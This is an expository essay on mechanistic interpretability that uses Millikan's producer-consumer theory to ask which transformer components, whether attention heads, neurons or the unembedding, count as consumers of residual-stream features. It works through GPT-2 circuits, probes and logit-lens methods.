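# What counts as the consumer of a residual-stream feature in a transformer

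## The residual stream and the idea of a consumer

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every token that might come next. To compute these scores, a transformer produces long lists of intermediate numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their internal workings, often say that some pattern in these numbers represents something, such as a language, a grammatical role or the truth of a statement. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a common, weak sense of the word, in which any internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so that a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

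Some philosophers hold that a state represents something only if another part of the system uses it, and that what it represents depends at least partly on that use. They call the part that uses it the consumer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes up this idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea and argues that it makes the study of internal mechanisms essential for finding out what large language models represent. But it is not obvious what in a transformer would count as the consumer. A pattern that arises halfway through the network can influence dozens of later parts, and nothing in the design marks one of them as its user. Making progress on this question requires a fairly exact description of the transformer and an equally exact account of what a consumer is.

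### How a transformer passes information

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient case because it is small and has the same general plan as much larger models. It has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. Each layer holds twelve attention heads, which run side by side, followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Before layer 0, the model turns each token, together with its place in the text, into a vector of 768 numbers. Every position in the text then has its own running vector, and a head or an MLP layer can change that vector in only one way, by adding another vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is a plain sum:

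residual stream = initial embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as a communication channel through which each layer passes its results to later layers. The stream itself does no processing. A component's output stays in the sum unless a later component adds the negative of that output. They saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this, clearing space that other components had filled.

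Before a component reads the stream, the model normalises it by subtracting the average of the 768 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and then rescaling and shifting each coordinate by amounts fixed in training. An MLP layer multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives each of its 3,072 neurons a weighted sum of the coordinates. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its sum, and a second matrix turns the neurons' outputs into a vector of 768 numbers, which the layer adds back to the stream. All this happens separately at each position.

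Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head uses three sets of input weights to compute a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. At a given position, it compares the query with the keys there and at all earlier positions, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. An output matrix then maps this average back into the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what information it carries from them.

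After layer 11, the model normalises the stream one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The logits at each position determine the model's prediction for the next token.

### Features as directions

Here, a feature is a direction in the residual stream whose strength varies with some property of the input or the upcoming output. The strength is the dot product of the stream and the direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

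Suppose the stream has three dimensions instead of 768 and holds the vector (3, 1, 2), and the feature is the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. The feature's strength is then 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. If an MLP layer adds (1.2, 0, 1.6), which is twice the feature's direction, the strength rises by 2 to 5.4. If a head adds (0.8, 5, −0.6) instead, the stream changes more, but the strength stays at 3.4 because this vector is at right angles to the feature (0.48 + 0 − 0.48 = 0). The stream can therefore carry many features at once without interference if their directions are at right angles to each other.

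Similar arithmetic determines how much of a feature a component reads, which depends on the angle between the feature and the component's weights. Ignoring normalisation for now, a neuron with input weights (1, 0, 0) receives 0.6 for every unit of the feature, and one with weights (0.8, 0, −0.6) receives nothing.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The numbers that make up a direction therefore matter only in relation to the weights that write to the stream and the weights that read from it. This gives some reason to look at what happens downstream of a feature, but by itself it gives just as much reason to look upstream.

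The idea that features are directions is a working assumption. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have criticised it, and cites an experiment that found 800 orthogonal vectors that each steered a model towards writing code. The method may have been at fault, or a single concept may have many directions. If a concept does have many directions, the consumers of each would have to be identified separately, because they might differ.

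### Counting the possible readers

If the MLP of layer 5 in GPT-2 small writes a feature into the stream, the first components that can read it are in layer 6, because the heads of layer 5 have already run. Layers 6 to 11 contain 6 × 12 = 72 heads and 6 MLP layers. With the unembedding, that makes 79 components with direct access, meaning that they can read the feature from the stream without another component in between. Each head has three sets of input weights (query, key and value), so the 72 heads have 216 points of entry. A feature that alters a head's queries has a quite different effect from one that alters its values.

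The number of indirect paths grows much faster. A head in layer 7 may read the feature and write something that the MLP in layer 9 reads, and so on up to the logits. In each of the six layers, a path can go through one of the twelve heads or skip them (13 options), then go through the MLP or skip it (2 options). That gives 26 options per layer and 26⁶, or about 309 million, paths from the feature to the unembedding, even without distinguishing between positions or between queries, keys and values.

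Token positions also complicate the count. If a text has ten tokens and the feature appears at the fourth, the MLP layers, the unembedding and the heads' queries can read it only at that position. But every head can use the keys and values computed there at positions four to ten. Each of the 72 heads thus has seven occasions to draw on the feature, 504 in all. Since only the heads carry information between positions, the model's prediction of the eleventh token can depend on this feature only through them. It seems more sensible to count 72 heads than 504 occasions, because a head uses the same weights at every position. Still, a feature may have no effect at the position where it arises and affect only the computation several tokens later.

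The figure of 79 counts opportunities to respond to a given feature, and it is harder to say how many components do respond. A head in GPT-2 small works with only 64 dimensions at a time, and Elhage and colleagues observe that heads using such small subspaces can easily avoid interacting, so many heads may be nearly insensitive to a given feature. But normalisation makes complete insensitivity rare. The model divides the stream by its standard deviation, so a stronger feature shrinks everything else that a component receives. In the three-dimensional example, adding two units of the feature raises the standard deviation from about 0.82 to about 1.39, which shrinks every other message to about 59 per cent of its former size. With 768 dimensions, a single feature will usually account for much less of the total, so the effect will be slight but seldom exactly zero. Almost any feature therefore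 makes some causal difference to almost every later component, and the notion of a consumer would be nearly empty if any causal difference were enough to qualify.

### Millikan's account of producers and consumers

The best-known theory of consumers comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who set it out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and more briefly in "Biosemantics" (1989). It belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents in terms of functions, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood.

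Millikan calls a function of this kind a proper function. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) describes the proper function of a type of thing as "what it has been doing to account for its continued reproduction". Because this definition depends on the type's past, a thing can have a function that it cannot perform. For example, a can-opener that is too badly damaged to open cans still has the function of opening them (Kingsbury, *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*). This allows for error in representation, because a device can fail to perform its function. A theory on which a state represents whatever it correlates with struggles to explain how the state could ever be wrong.

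Millikan's example is the honey bee's dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other bees watch and fly out. The producer is the mechanism in the dancer that generates the dance. The consumers are the mechanisms in the watching bees that turn the pattern of the dance into a direction of flight, and their proper function is to get the bees to nectar. To find out what the dance represents, Millikan asks how these mechanisms succeeded on the past occasions that explain why bees still have them. They succeeded because the dance corresponded to the location of nectar by a fixed rule and the watchers flew by the same rule. That correspondence is a Normal condition of their success (the capital letter marks a technical term), so the content of a given dance is that there is nectar in a particular direction at a particular distance.

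A "Normal" condition is part of the explanation of how the mechanism has historically done its job, and it need not be usual. Most flights might fail without changing the content, provided that enough had succeeded because the condition held to keep the mechanism in existence. Kingsbury stresses that the condition is also not strictly necessary or sufficient for success. A bee that follows a mistaken dance may find other flowers by luck, and a bee that follows a correct one may never arrive. Neither event affects the content, because neither is part of that historical explanation.

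Bees also need air to fly, but nobody would say that the dance is about air. Millikan's answer is that represented conditions vary with the form of the representation. A dance at a different angle corresponds to a place in a different direction from the hive, but the air stays the same. The rule also covers dances that no bee has performed before. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls the functions that such items inherit from the devices that produce them "derived proper functions". This matters for transformers because the exact vector in the residual stream may well never have occurred before.

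Starting from the consumer helps because the dance is regularly related to many things, including the nectar, the dancer's route home and any scents it met on the way. All of these may help explain how the dance came about, but only the nectar explains how the watching bees came to be fed. Whether this narrows the content enough is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports the objection that many circumstances could spoil the benefit, and that Millikan's theory seems to include the absence of each one in the content. The dance would then mean something like "nectar in that direction and no spider waiting in the flowers". The problem is probably worse in a transformer, where the success of any one component depends on so much else in the stream.

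Millikan also holds that a primitive signal like the dance has two contents at once. It describes where the nectar is and directs the watching bees there. The same could plausibly be true of a feature that varies with both something in the text so far and the word the model is about to produce.

Producer and consumer are harder to tell apart inside a single system than among bees, where they are different animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan sometimes writes as if they were different sub-systems, and sometimes as if they were the same system before and after the representation occurs. For a transformer, the first description suggests that the consumers are individual heads and MLP layers, and the second suggests that the consumer is everything that runs after the feature appears. The theory does not require a consumer to be intelligent or to have thoughts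 of its own, so neither option is ruled out at the outset.

The co-adaptation condition also requires that producer and consumer have been shaped to work with each other, so that each depends on the other to do its job. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a commentary on Millikan's work, formulates this in terms of evolution. The two have evolved together, and the Normal conditions for one to perform its function include the other's performing its own. A bee colony benefits from the dance only if the dancers keep to the rule and the watchers fly where the dance directs them. In Millikan's words, signals and the proper responses to them are each "dependent on and tailored to the other". Philosophers disagree on whether training can give the parts of a neural network this kind of history, and some theories of content don't use consumers at all.

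### Readers, consumers and probes

It helps to distinguish a feature's readers from its consumers, though people often use one word for both. A reader is any component whose output depends causally on the feature. A consumer is a reader whose use of the feature helps determine what the feature represents, so a component can be a reader without being a consumer.

Kingsbury gives an example that separates causally depending on a representation from using it as one. A desire for something sweet leads a person to eat chocolate, and the person's digestive system then processes the sugar. The digestive system depends causally on the desire, and even performs its own function because of it, but does not use the desire as a representation. The machinery of inference and action does, because it combines the desire with beliefs about where the chocolate is. Components that seem to clear space in the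 residual stream raise a similar doubt. A head that takes in a feature and writes out its negative counts as a reader, and its output closely follows the feature's strength, but it is unclear whether the head uses the feature in any way that could bear on what the feature is about.

"Consumer" is also a more theoretical term than "reader". Experiments can show whether a component is a reader, given some agreement on how large its effect must be, but whether it is a consumer also depends on one's theory of what fixes content. A follower of Millikan will want to know what the component's function is and how it came to have it, while someone with a less demanding theory may want to know only what the component does with the feature now. Baker and colleagues distinguish states that a system uses from states that merely carry information in a usable format. By "use" they mean a causal effect on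 downstream processes, which is closer to reading than to consuming.

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on the internal states of a finished model, so it is neither of these. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the standard description. The researcher runs an original model *f*, which might judge the sentiment of a text, on many inputs *x* and collects its intermediate states *f*ₗ(*x*). The researcher then trains a second model *g* to predict some property *z* from those states, such as each word's part of speech. If *g* is linear, as it usually is, its weights for a property pick out a direction, and this is one common way of finding features. The probe does not read the feature as part of the network, because no head, MLP layer or logit depends on it and deleting it leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Similarly, a biologist can work out from a bee's dance where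 the nectar is, but this has no bearing on what the dance means to the hive.

A successful probe shows that information is present, a claim that *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends against scepticism. But the information may not be what the probe was meant to detect. The paper discusses Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes did poorly on negated statements, apparently because they had picked up on something that correlated with truth in the training data. Even a probe that tracks the right property measures only whether information is available, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites work in which probes found features that the model did not use for its task. *Does the brain represent words?* (2018) describes a similar case in brain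 research, where decoders mapped brain scans of people taking in sentences onto the internal states of several artificial networks, each built for a different task. All but one of the networks gave results above chance. It would be rash to infer that the brain performs all of those tasks in the same way as the networks, and the paper endorses the view that a claim about representation is incomplete until it describes the mechanisms that produce and consume the state.

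The best defence of linear probes is that they resemble components that could read the stream. Baker and colleagues explain that researchers use simple decoders to approximate what the next layer or brain area could extract. In a transformer the resemblance is close, because an MLP neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the normalised stream, much as a linear probe takes a weighted sum of its input vector. So a successful probe on the stream after layer 5 is good evidence that a neuron in layer 6 could pick up the property. It does not show whether any of the 18,432 neurons in layers 6 to 11 has weights that do so.

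An engineer could also connect a probe to the model so that, for example, a high reading cuts off the reply. The probe would then be a new part of the combined system, and because its behaviour depends on the feature, it could fairly be said to read it. By Millikan's standard it would still not be a consumer, at least at first, because the layers that write the feature were trained before the probe existed.

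## The view that single attention heads and MLP layers are the consumers

The simplest proposal is that a feature's consumers are the individual attention heads and MLP layers that read it. On this view, if a head in layer 3 writes a feature and a head in layer 7 behaves differently because of it, the head in layer 7 is the consumer. This is close to how interpretability researchers usually talk. It also fits Millikan's bee example fairly well, since one part of the system makes a signal and another part, with its own machinery, responds to it.

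The best argument for this view is that each attention head and MLP layer has its own input weights, learned in training, which determine which directions in the residual stream can affect it. Those directions are therefore a property of the network and do not depend on what a researcher's probe could extract or how anyone interprets the feature.

A head's input weights limit quite tightly what it can read from the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the query weights map the stream's 768 dimensions to 64, so there is a 704-dimensional space of directions that don't affect the query. The keys and values each have a similar space. A single neuron is more limited still, because it receives only one weighted sum. But an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, four times the number of dimensions in the stream, so a change in almost any direction will alter the input to some of them. Calling the whole layer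 a consumer would therefore rule out almost nothing, so the argument from input weights favours treating neurons, rather than MLP layers, as consumers.

### Reading by query, key and value

Write xᵢ for the normalised stream at position i, and Q, K, V and O for a head's query, key, value and output matrices. Leaving out a constant scaling, the head computes:

attention score from position i to position j = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

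output at position i = sum over j of aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues treat the four matrices as two products, the query-key matrix QᵀK and the output-value matrix OV, because choosing which positions to attend to is separable from moving information between them. When the attention weights are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream.

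A feature's effect on a head depends on whether it enters through the query, key or value. Suppose a very small head has a query that is a single number with input weights (1, 0, 0). Each unit of the feature from the earlier example, whose direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then adds 0.6 to the query. If the key at some earlier position is 5, each unit adds 3 to the attention score for that position. If the key there is 0, the feature doesn't change that score, however strong it is. A query therefore has an effect only in combination with keys, and a key only in combination with queries at the same or later positions. A value matters only to the extent that the head attends to its position.

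When a later head reads what an earlier one wrote, Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and they measure it from the weights alone. Let B be the earlier head's output-value matrix. Let A be the later head's output-value matrix for reading by value, QᵀK for reading by key, or the transpose of QᵀK for reading by query. Then:

composition score = ‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each head read one direction and wrote one direction, the score would be the absolute value of the cosine between the direction the earlier head writes and the direction the later head reads. For example, an earlier head that writes along (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a score of 0.6 with a later head that reads along (1, 0, 0), and a score of 0 with one that reads along (0.8, 0, −0.6).

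The score is computed from the weights alone, without text or experiments, so it is a nearly pure expression of the component view. It is also easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in their code, which had measured something closer to whether a later head builds its queries from the subspace that the earlier head writes to. The corrected diagram kept the main connection and showed several others.

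### How an induction head works

The best-known case of one head reading another's output is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the text is "Harry Potter smiled. Then Harry", with each word a single token, and the model must predict the next token.

At the position of "Potter", a head in an early layer attends one position back and writes a feature that amounts to "the previous token was *Harry*". In a later layer, the induction head's key weights read this feature, so its key at "Potter" reflects the token "Harry" rather than "Potter". At the second "Harry", its query weights read the current token. The query matches the key at "Potter", so the head attends there. Its value weights read that token's identity, and its output raises the logit for "Potter".

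In an invented example, the match gives a score of 5 and nine other positions have scores of 0, so the head puts about 94 per cent of its attention on "Potter". Without the previous-token feature in the key, all ten scores would be 0 and "Potter" would get 10 per cent. The feature here only determines where the head copies from and contributes nothing to what it copies.

Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The heads continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which word usually follows which don't help. The weights also fitted the explanation, since the relevant query-key products had the pattern expected of a matrix that matches a token to itself, and the output-value products had the pattern expected of one that copies.

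This example supports the view that content depends on consumers. The previous-token head's attention pattern shows that it moves information forward by one position, but not what the information is for. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who overlooked the connection through the keys would misunderstand the head's role entirely. The feature the head writes at "Potter" correlates with the preceding token being "Harry", but also with many other things, such as the text being about a person. The induction head attends to the right place because the preceding token was "Harry", which is a reason to include that token in the content and leave out the other correlates.

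### Channels between heads

Raw composition scores are much less informative in a model with MLPs and a dozen layers. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested them on a part of GPT-2 small that earlier research had mapped. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A mover head, 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), copies a name to the end of the sentence. Four inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, steer it away from the repeated name, and a duplicate-token head, 3.0, signals to some of them that a name has already occurred. Although these heads were known to interact, their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of randomly chosen heads.

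Simple arithmetic suggests that a perfect channel along a single direction would barely raise the composition score between two heads. Suppose each head reads and writes 64 directions with equal strength. If the directions are random, the score will be about 0.036. If one of the directions that the first head writes coincides exactly with one that the second head reads, the score rises only to about 0.039.

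Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into 64 parts with the singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write one direction. With this split, the shared direction in the invented case above would score 0.125 against a background of 0.036. In GPT-2 small, one part of head 8.6 had a composition score with the mover head that was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's parts. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant part, and the duplicate-token head had two.

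They then deleted these parts and measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-connected part of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though the effect was small for head 7.3. In another test they kept only one part of each inhibition head. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the best-connected parts, and to 0.04 when they kept the parts that the heads write most strongly. So most of what these heads write has almost no effect on what the mover head does with names, which someone who studied only the producers could easily have missed.

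The channel also carries a signal more abstract than a name. Merullo and colleagues took 200 sentences, half with each order of names, and replaced the output of head 8.10 with points along the single line that its best-connected part writes to. Moving along the line in one direction shifted the mover head's attention away from the first name, whichever name that was, and moving in the other direction shifted it away from the second. The feature seems to mean something like "not the first one".

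In a further experiment, the model sees a list of objects, then all but one of them in a new order, and has to supply the missing one. The researchers used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. When they set three inhibition components to values suited to the position of the right answer, accuracy on three objects rose from 64 to 86 per cent. On eight objects it reached about 51 per cent, roughly the unaltered model's level on four. Because the researchers supplied the position of the answer, the gain shows what the mover head can read from the channel, not what the model can work out unaided. The channel also has limited capacity. With nine or ten objects, the regions that represented different positions became small and began to break up.

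But the method found no dominant part for the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head in the same model. Reading by key may take more dimensions, so we can't assume that every reader responds to a single direction.

### Neurons as readers

A neuron reads the stream more simply than a head does. It computes a weighted sum of the stream's components and adds its output vector to the stream roughly in proportion to how far that sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose the input weights are (1, 0, 0), the threshold is 1 and the output vector is (0, 2, 0). If the stream contains only the feature (0.6, 0, 0.8) at strength 1, the weighted sum is 0.6 and the neuron adds nothing. At strength 3, the sum is 1.8, which exceeds the threshold by 0.8, so the neuron adds 0.8 × (0, 2, 0) = (0, 1.6, 0). GPT-2 uses a smooth version of this rule.

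Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave an early and influential account of what neurons read. They described each neuron as a memory whose input weights are a key (distinct from an attention head's keys) and whose output vector is the value stored under it. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled neuron, such as passages that are about television programmes or that end in "substitutes". These patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the retrieved passages.

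The same study gives reasons to doubt that a neuron is a natural unit. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, even though they looked only at the inputs that activated it most strongly. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. If each neuron is a consumer, many of them respond to a mix of patterns, and what the layer does with a feature emerges only from the sum of their outputs. However, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that neurons are almost as interpretable as the features produced by tools trained specifically to break down a model's internal states.

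Many current models have gated neurons, which take two dot products with the stream, pass one through a function that suppresses most negative values, and multiply the results. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the two sets of input weights in 12 models and found them nearly at right angles in most neurons, so most of these neurons read two different directions. Both directions could still indicate the same feature. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1), and a neuron that reads both will respond positively to (1, 1) and to fewer other inputs than a neuron that reads only one. One neuron in OLMo-7B seems to detect in this way when "well" is a likely next word, and it then makes "well" more likely, for example after "Oh".

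A component's weights may not show which feature it reads, because neither of a neuron's two input vectors has to be the direction of the feature itself. Gerstner and Schütze therefore caution against treating the geometry of weights as a direct guide to meaning, and their case studies use the texts that activate each neuron as well as its weights.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, try to connect weights to features more directly. They split each weight matrix into components, each with a read direction, a write direction and a gate that determines when the component is active. They define a "read effect" as the change in a component's gate when they remove a feature from the stream. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, for example, they found an MLP component that reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox and is strongly connected to another component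 that writes features for news in general.

This is nearly a definition of a reader, and it could in principle settle which components read which features, but testing every pair would take too much compute. With 6,144 features and 6,144 components, a single matrix would require about 38 million comparisons. Cao and colleagues instead build the pairing into the method, so that the same learned number measures a feature's strength and gates one component. The resulting components can still be tested, and removing a pair of them from inhibition head 8.6 largely abolished the expected attention pattern. But because the method imposes the one-to-one match between features and components, the match is not evidence that each feature has a single natural reader.

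### Which unit is the consumer?

Training need not divide the work along the architecture's boundaries between heads and neurons. This is a problem for the argument from input weights, because those boundaries had seemed to mark where one consumer ends and another begins.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute for the attention layers of two models. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the substitute replaced each layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 much simpler units, only 64 of which are active at any token. About a quarter of the units corresponded to work that the original model spread over several heads. One unit carried out induction specifically for the word "you", which the original model split almost equally between two heads. A single head can also do several kinds of work. He and colleagues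 cite earlier research on heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and also help to form acronyms.

An example from the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, shows how little a single unit may read. For "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the end of the sum. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number to which all three respond. If anything here consumes a representation of 36, it is the group or something that reads the group's combined output.

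Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reached a similar result from the weights. They split the matrices of a four-layer model into about 10,000 active subcomponents that each read one direction, and trained the split so that as few as possible would be necessary for any input. One head puts around 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, and by the usual criteria it is the layer's previous-token head. But the query subcomponent most responsible for this behaviour extends across several heads. Deleting it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. However, the heads seemed to take different information from those tokens, because their value weights read largely separate parts of the stream.

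So the query and key side of a job can belong to a group of heads while the value side belongs to each head separately. Even so, it seems better to treat a head's three inputs as roles than as consumers themselves, and to say that a head, or a group of heads, consumes a feature *as a key*. The induction head reads the previous-token feature only through its keys, but a key does nothing without a query, so a set of key weights has no response of its own that could succeed or fail.

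For a follower of Millikan, the natural unit is whatever training shaped to do a job, and this could well be a group rather than a single head or layer. But the architecture doesn't set the boundaries of such groups, and the 72 heads in layers 6 to 11 of GPT-2 small alone form more than 10²¹ of them, so one needs a principle for choosing. Decomposition methods provide such principles, but their results do not yet agree. Cao and colleagues tested their own components and those found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method. They gave a language model four texts that activate one component and a fifth that activates another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. On a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, the language model picked correctly 57 per cent of the time for Cao and colleagues' components and 22 per cent for those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The latter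 figure was higher on GPT-2 small, at 37 per cent, and Bushnaq and colleagues found their method's components highly interpretable in their own smaller model.

These units also leave out much of what the model does. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their model with only the subcomponents that their method marked as necessary, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. The units that the method finds are probably real patterns in the weights. But for now, the component view makes it easier to find good examples of consumers than to list them all.

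### Does a fixed linear read amount to use?

Even with the right unit, one could object that too much counts as reading. A direction chosen at random in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with a neuron's input weights, and about 29 per cent of its length falls within the 64 dimensions that a head's query can read. For most actual features, then, whether a component can read them is a matter of degree, even if one ignores normalisation.

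A strong read is not enough to make a component a consumer. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish how strongly the stream activates a subcomponent from whether the model needs that subcomponent for its output. One of their query subcomponents is strongly active on most forms of verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is active at "be" in "The inner product can be written as", but the model's output hardly depends on it there. It matters mainly after words like "it" and "there", as in "there is", because only these provide keys that match the query. The weights are the same and the read is strong in both cases, so neither is enough to tell whether the output depends on the subcomponent.

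The subcomponent could still be a consumer, since on Millikan's theory a thing keeps its function even when it isn't performing it. Its function could be to help detect phrases like "there is", even if it stays idle in most sentences. But the example does show that we can't infer that a component uses a feature just because it reads it.

A high composition score can also identify a possible reader without showing how it uses the signal. Merullo and colleagues searched GPT-2 small's weights for further connections to the mover head and found an especially strong one from part of head 8.3. Deleting this part changed the mover head's preference between the two names by less than 0.01. The part may do something else, since head 8.3 tends to attend to words that would make plausible continuations, but their attempts to confirm this gave inconsistent results. Establishing use requires causal tests,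 which have their own difficulties.

Responding to a feature also differs from passing it on. With the attention weights held fixed, a head applies the same linear map to whatever its value weights read. It copies the feature to another position, perhaps in a new direction, and some later component responds to the copy. This seems closer to passing the feature on than to using it. Reading through the query or key weights is a better candidate for use, because it changes which information the head selects. Reading by a neuron is also a better candidate when the neuron's threshold makes it write something new.

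Many neurons fall between these cases. Gerstner and Schütze found that a quarter of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, and up to half in some of its earlier layers, write largely along a direction that they read. Most of these neurons strengthen what is already there, but only when a second condition holds. In the last few layers of the models they studied, neurons tend to weaken it instead. It would be hard to call a neuron a feature's consumer if it only amplified that feature. But these neurons amplify selectively because of the second condition, and they usually add something related as well, since their input and output directions almost never match exactly.

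The remaining difficulty is defining success for a component's response. Whether a bee that follows a dance finds nectar depends little on the other bees in the air. But an induction head can attend to the right token and raise the right logit, only for a later head to lower it again. He et al. found a unit in Pythia-160M that works like this later head, attending to an earlier subject and suppressing its repetition. Training rewards the whole network's prediction rather than either head's own response, so a component's function, if it has one, must depend on how its output affects the final logits.

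## The view that the unembedding is the consumer

If the function of a head or neuron depends on its effect on the logits, the natural candidate for the consumer is the unembedding, which produces them. It is the only component whose output the training loss scores directly. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which the model computes from the logits alone. The unembedding is also the last component, so nothing can undo its output the way a later head can undo an induction head's.

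On this view, a feature represents what its effect on the logits indicates about the next token. A feature that raises the logit for "hair" represents that "hair" is likely to come next. This gives the feature the kind of success condition that Millikan's theory requires. Just as the watching bees find food when the nectar is where the dance indicates, the unembedding yields a good prediction when the text tends to continue with the tokens that the feature promotes. The feature can also be wrong, but a single surprising word wouldn't show that, because the feature only represents what is likely.

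### A feature's direct contribution to a logit

Because the stream is a sum, it is easy to calculate which tokens a feature promotes directly. Let v be the feature's direction, a the amount of it that some component has written, and r everything else in the final stream. Let uₜ be the unembedding's weights for token t, adjusted to absorb the subtraction of the mean and the fixed rescaling, and let s be the standard deviation by which the model divides. Leaving out a constant for each token:

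logit for t = uₜ · (a v + r) / s = a (uₜ · v) / s + (uₜ · r) / s

The first term, a (uₜ · v) / s, is the feature's direct contribution to the logit for t. If the feature is again (0.6, 0, 0.8), s is 1, and the weights are (2, 0, 1) for "Potter" and (1, 1, 0) for "smiled", then each unit of the feature adds 2.0 to the logit for "Potter" and 0.6 to the logit for "smiled". Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Each unit increases this difference by 1.4, which multiplies the odds of "Potter" over "smiled" by about 4.

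The amount a scales all the contributions equally, so it doesn't change their order. Multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix once therefore gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary that holds in every text. However, this calculation treats s as fixed, and s depends on everything in the stream, including the feature itself.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers first applied this calculation to whole states of the stream. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces the method, the logit lens, to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream after a middle layer, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. People usually read the list as the model's prediction so far.

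That reading assumes that middle layers write in the same directions that the unembedding reads. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the architecture doesn't guarantee this. A layer can store a concept along any direction that suits the layers after it, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one text, its output for GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21.

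The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix and a shift trained to make the result match the model's final prediction. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares it with the logit lens on about 200,000 tokens in a 12-layer model. After layer 0, the top token was the correct next token 3 per cent of the time with the logit lens and 9 per cent with the tuned lens. After layer 6 the figures were 11 and 19 per cent, and after the last layer both were 39 per cent. Early tuned-lens readouts consist mostly of very common tokens. To test whether this is a side effect of training the lens, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) had the lens learn from the most common token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early predictions.

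The tuned lens's better predictions don't make it a better guide to consumers, because its learned correction is a kind of probe. The correction is trained to match the final prediction, so it may pick up anything that correlates with that prediction, whether or not the model uses it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports the criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when the model goes through intermediate steps that it doesn't output.

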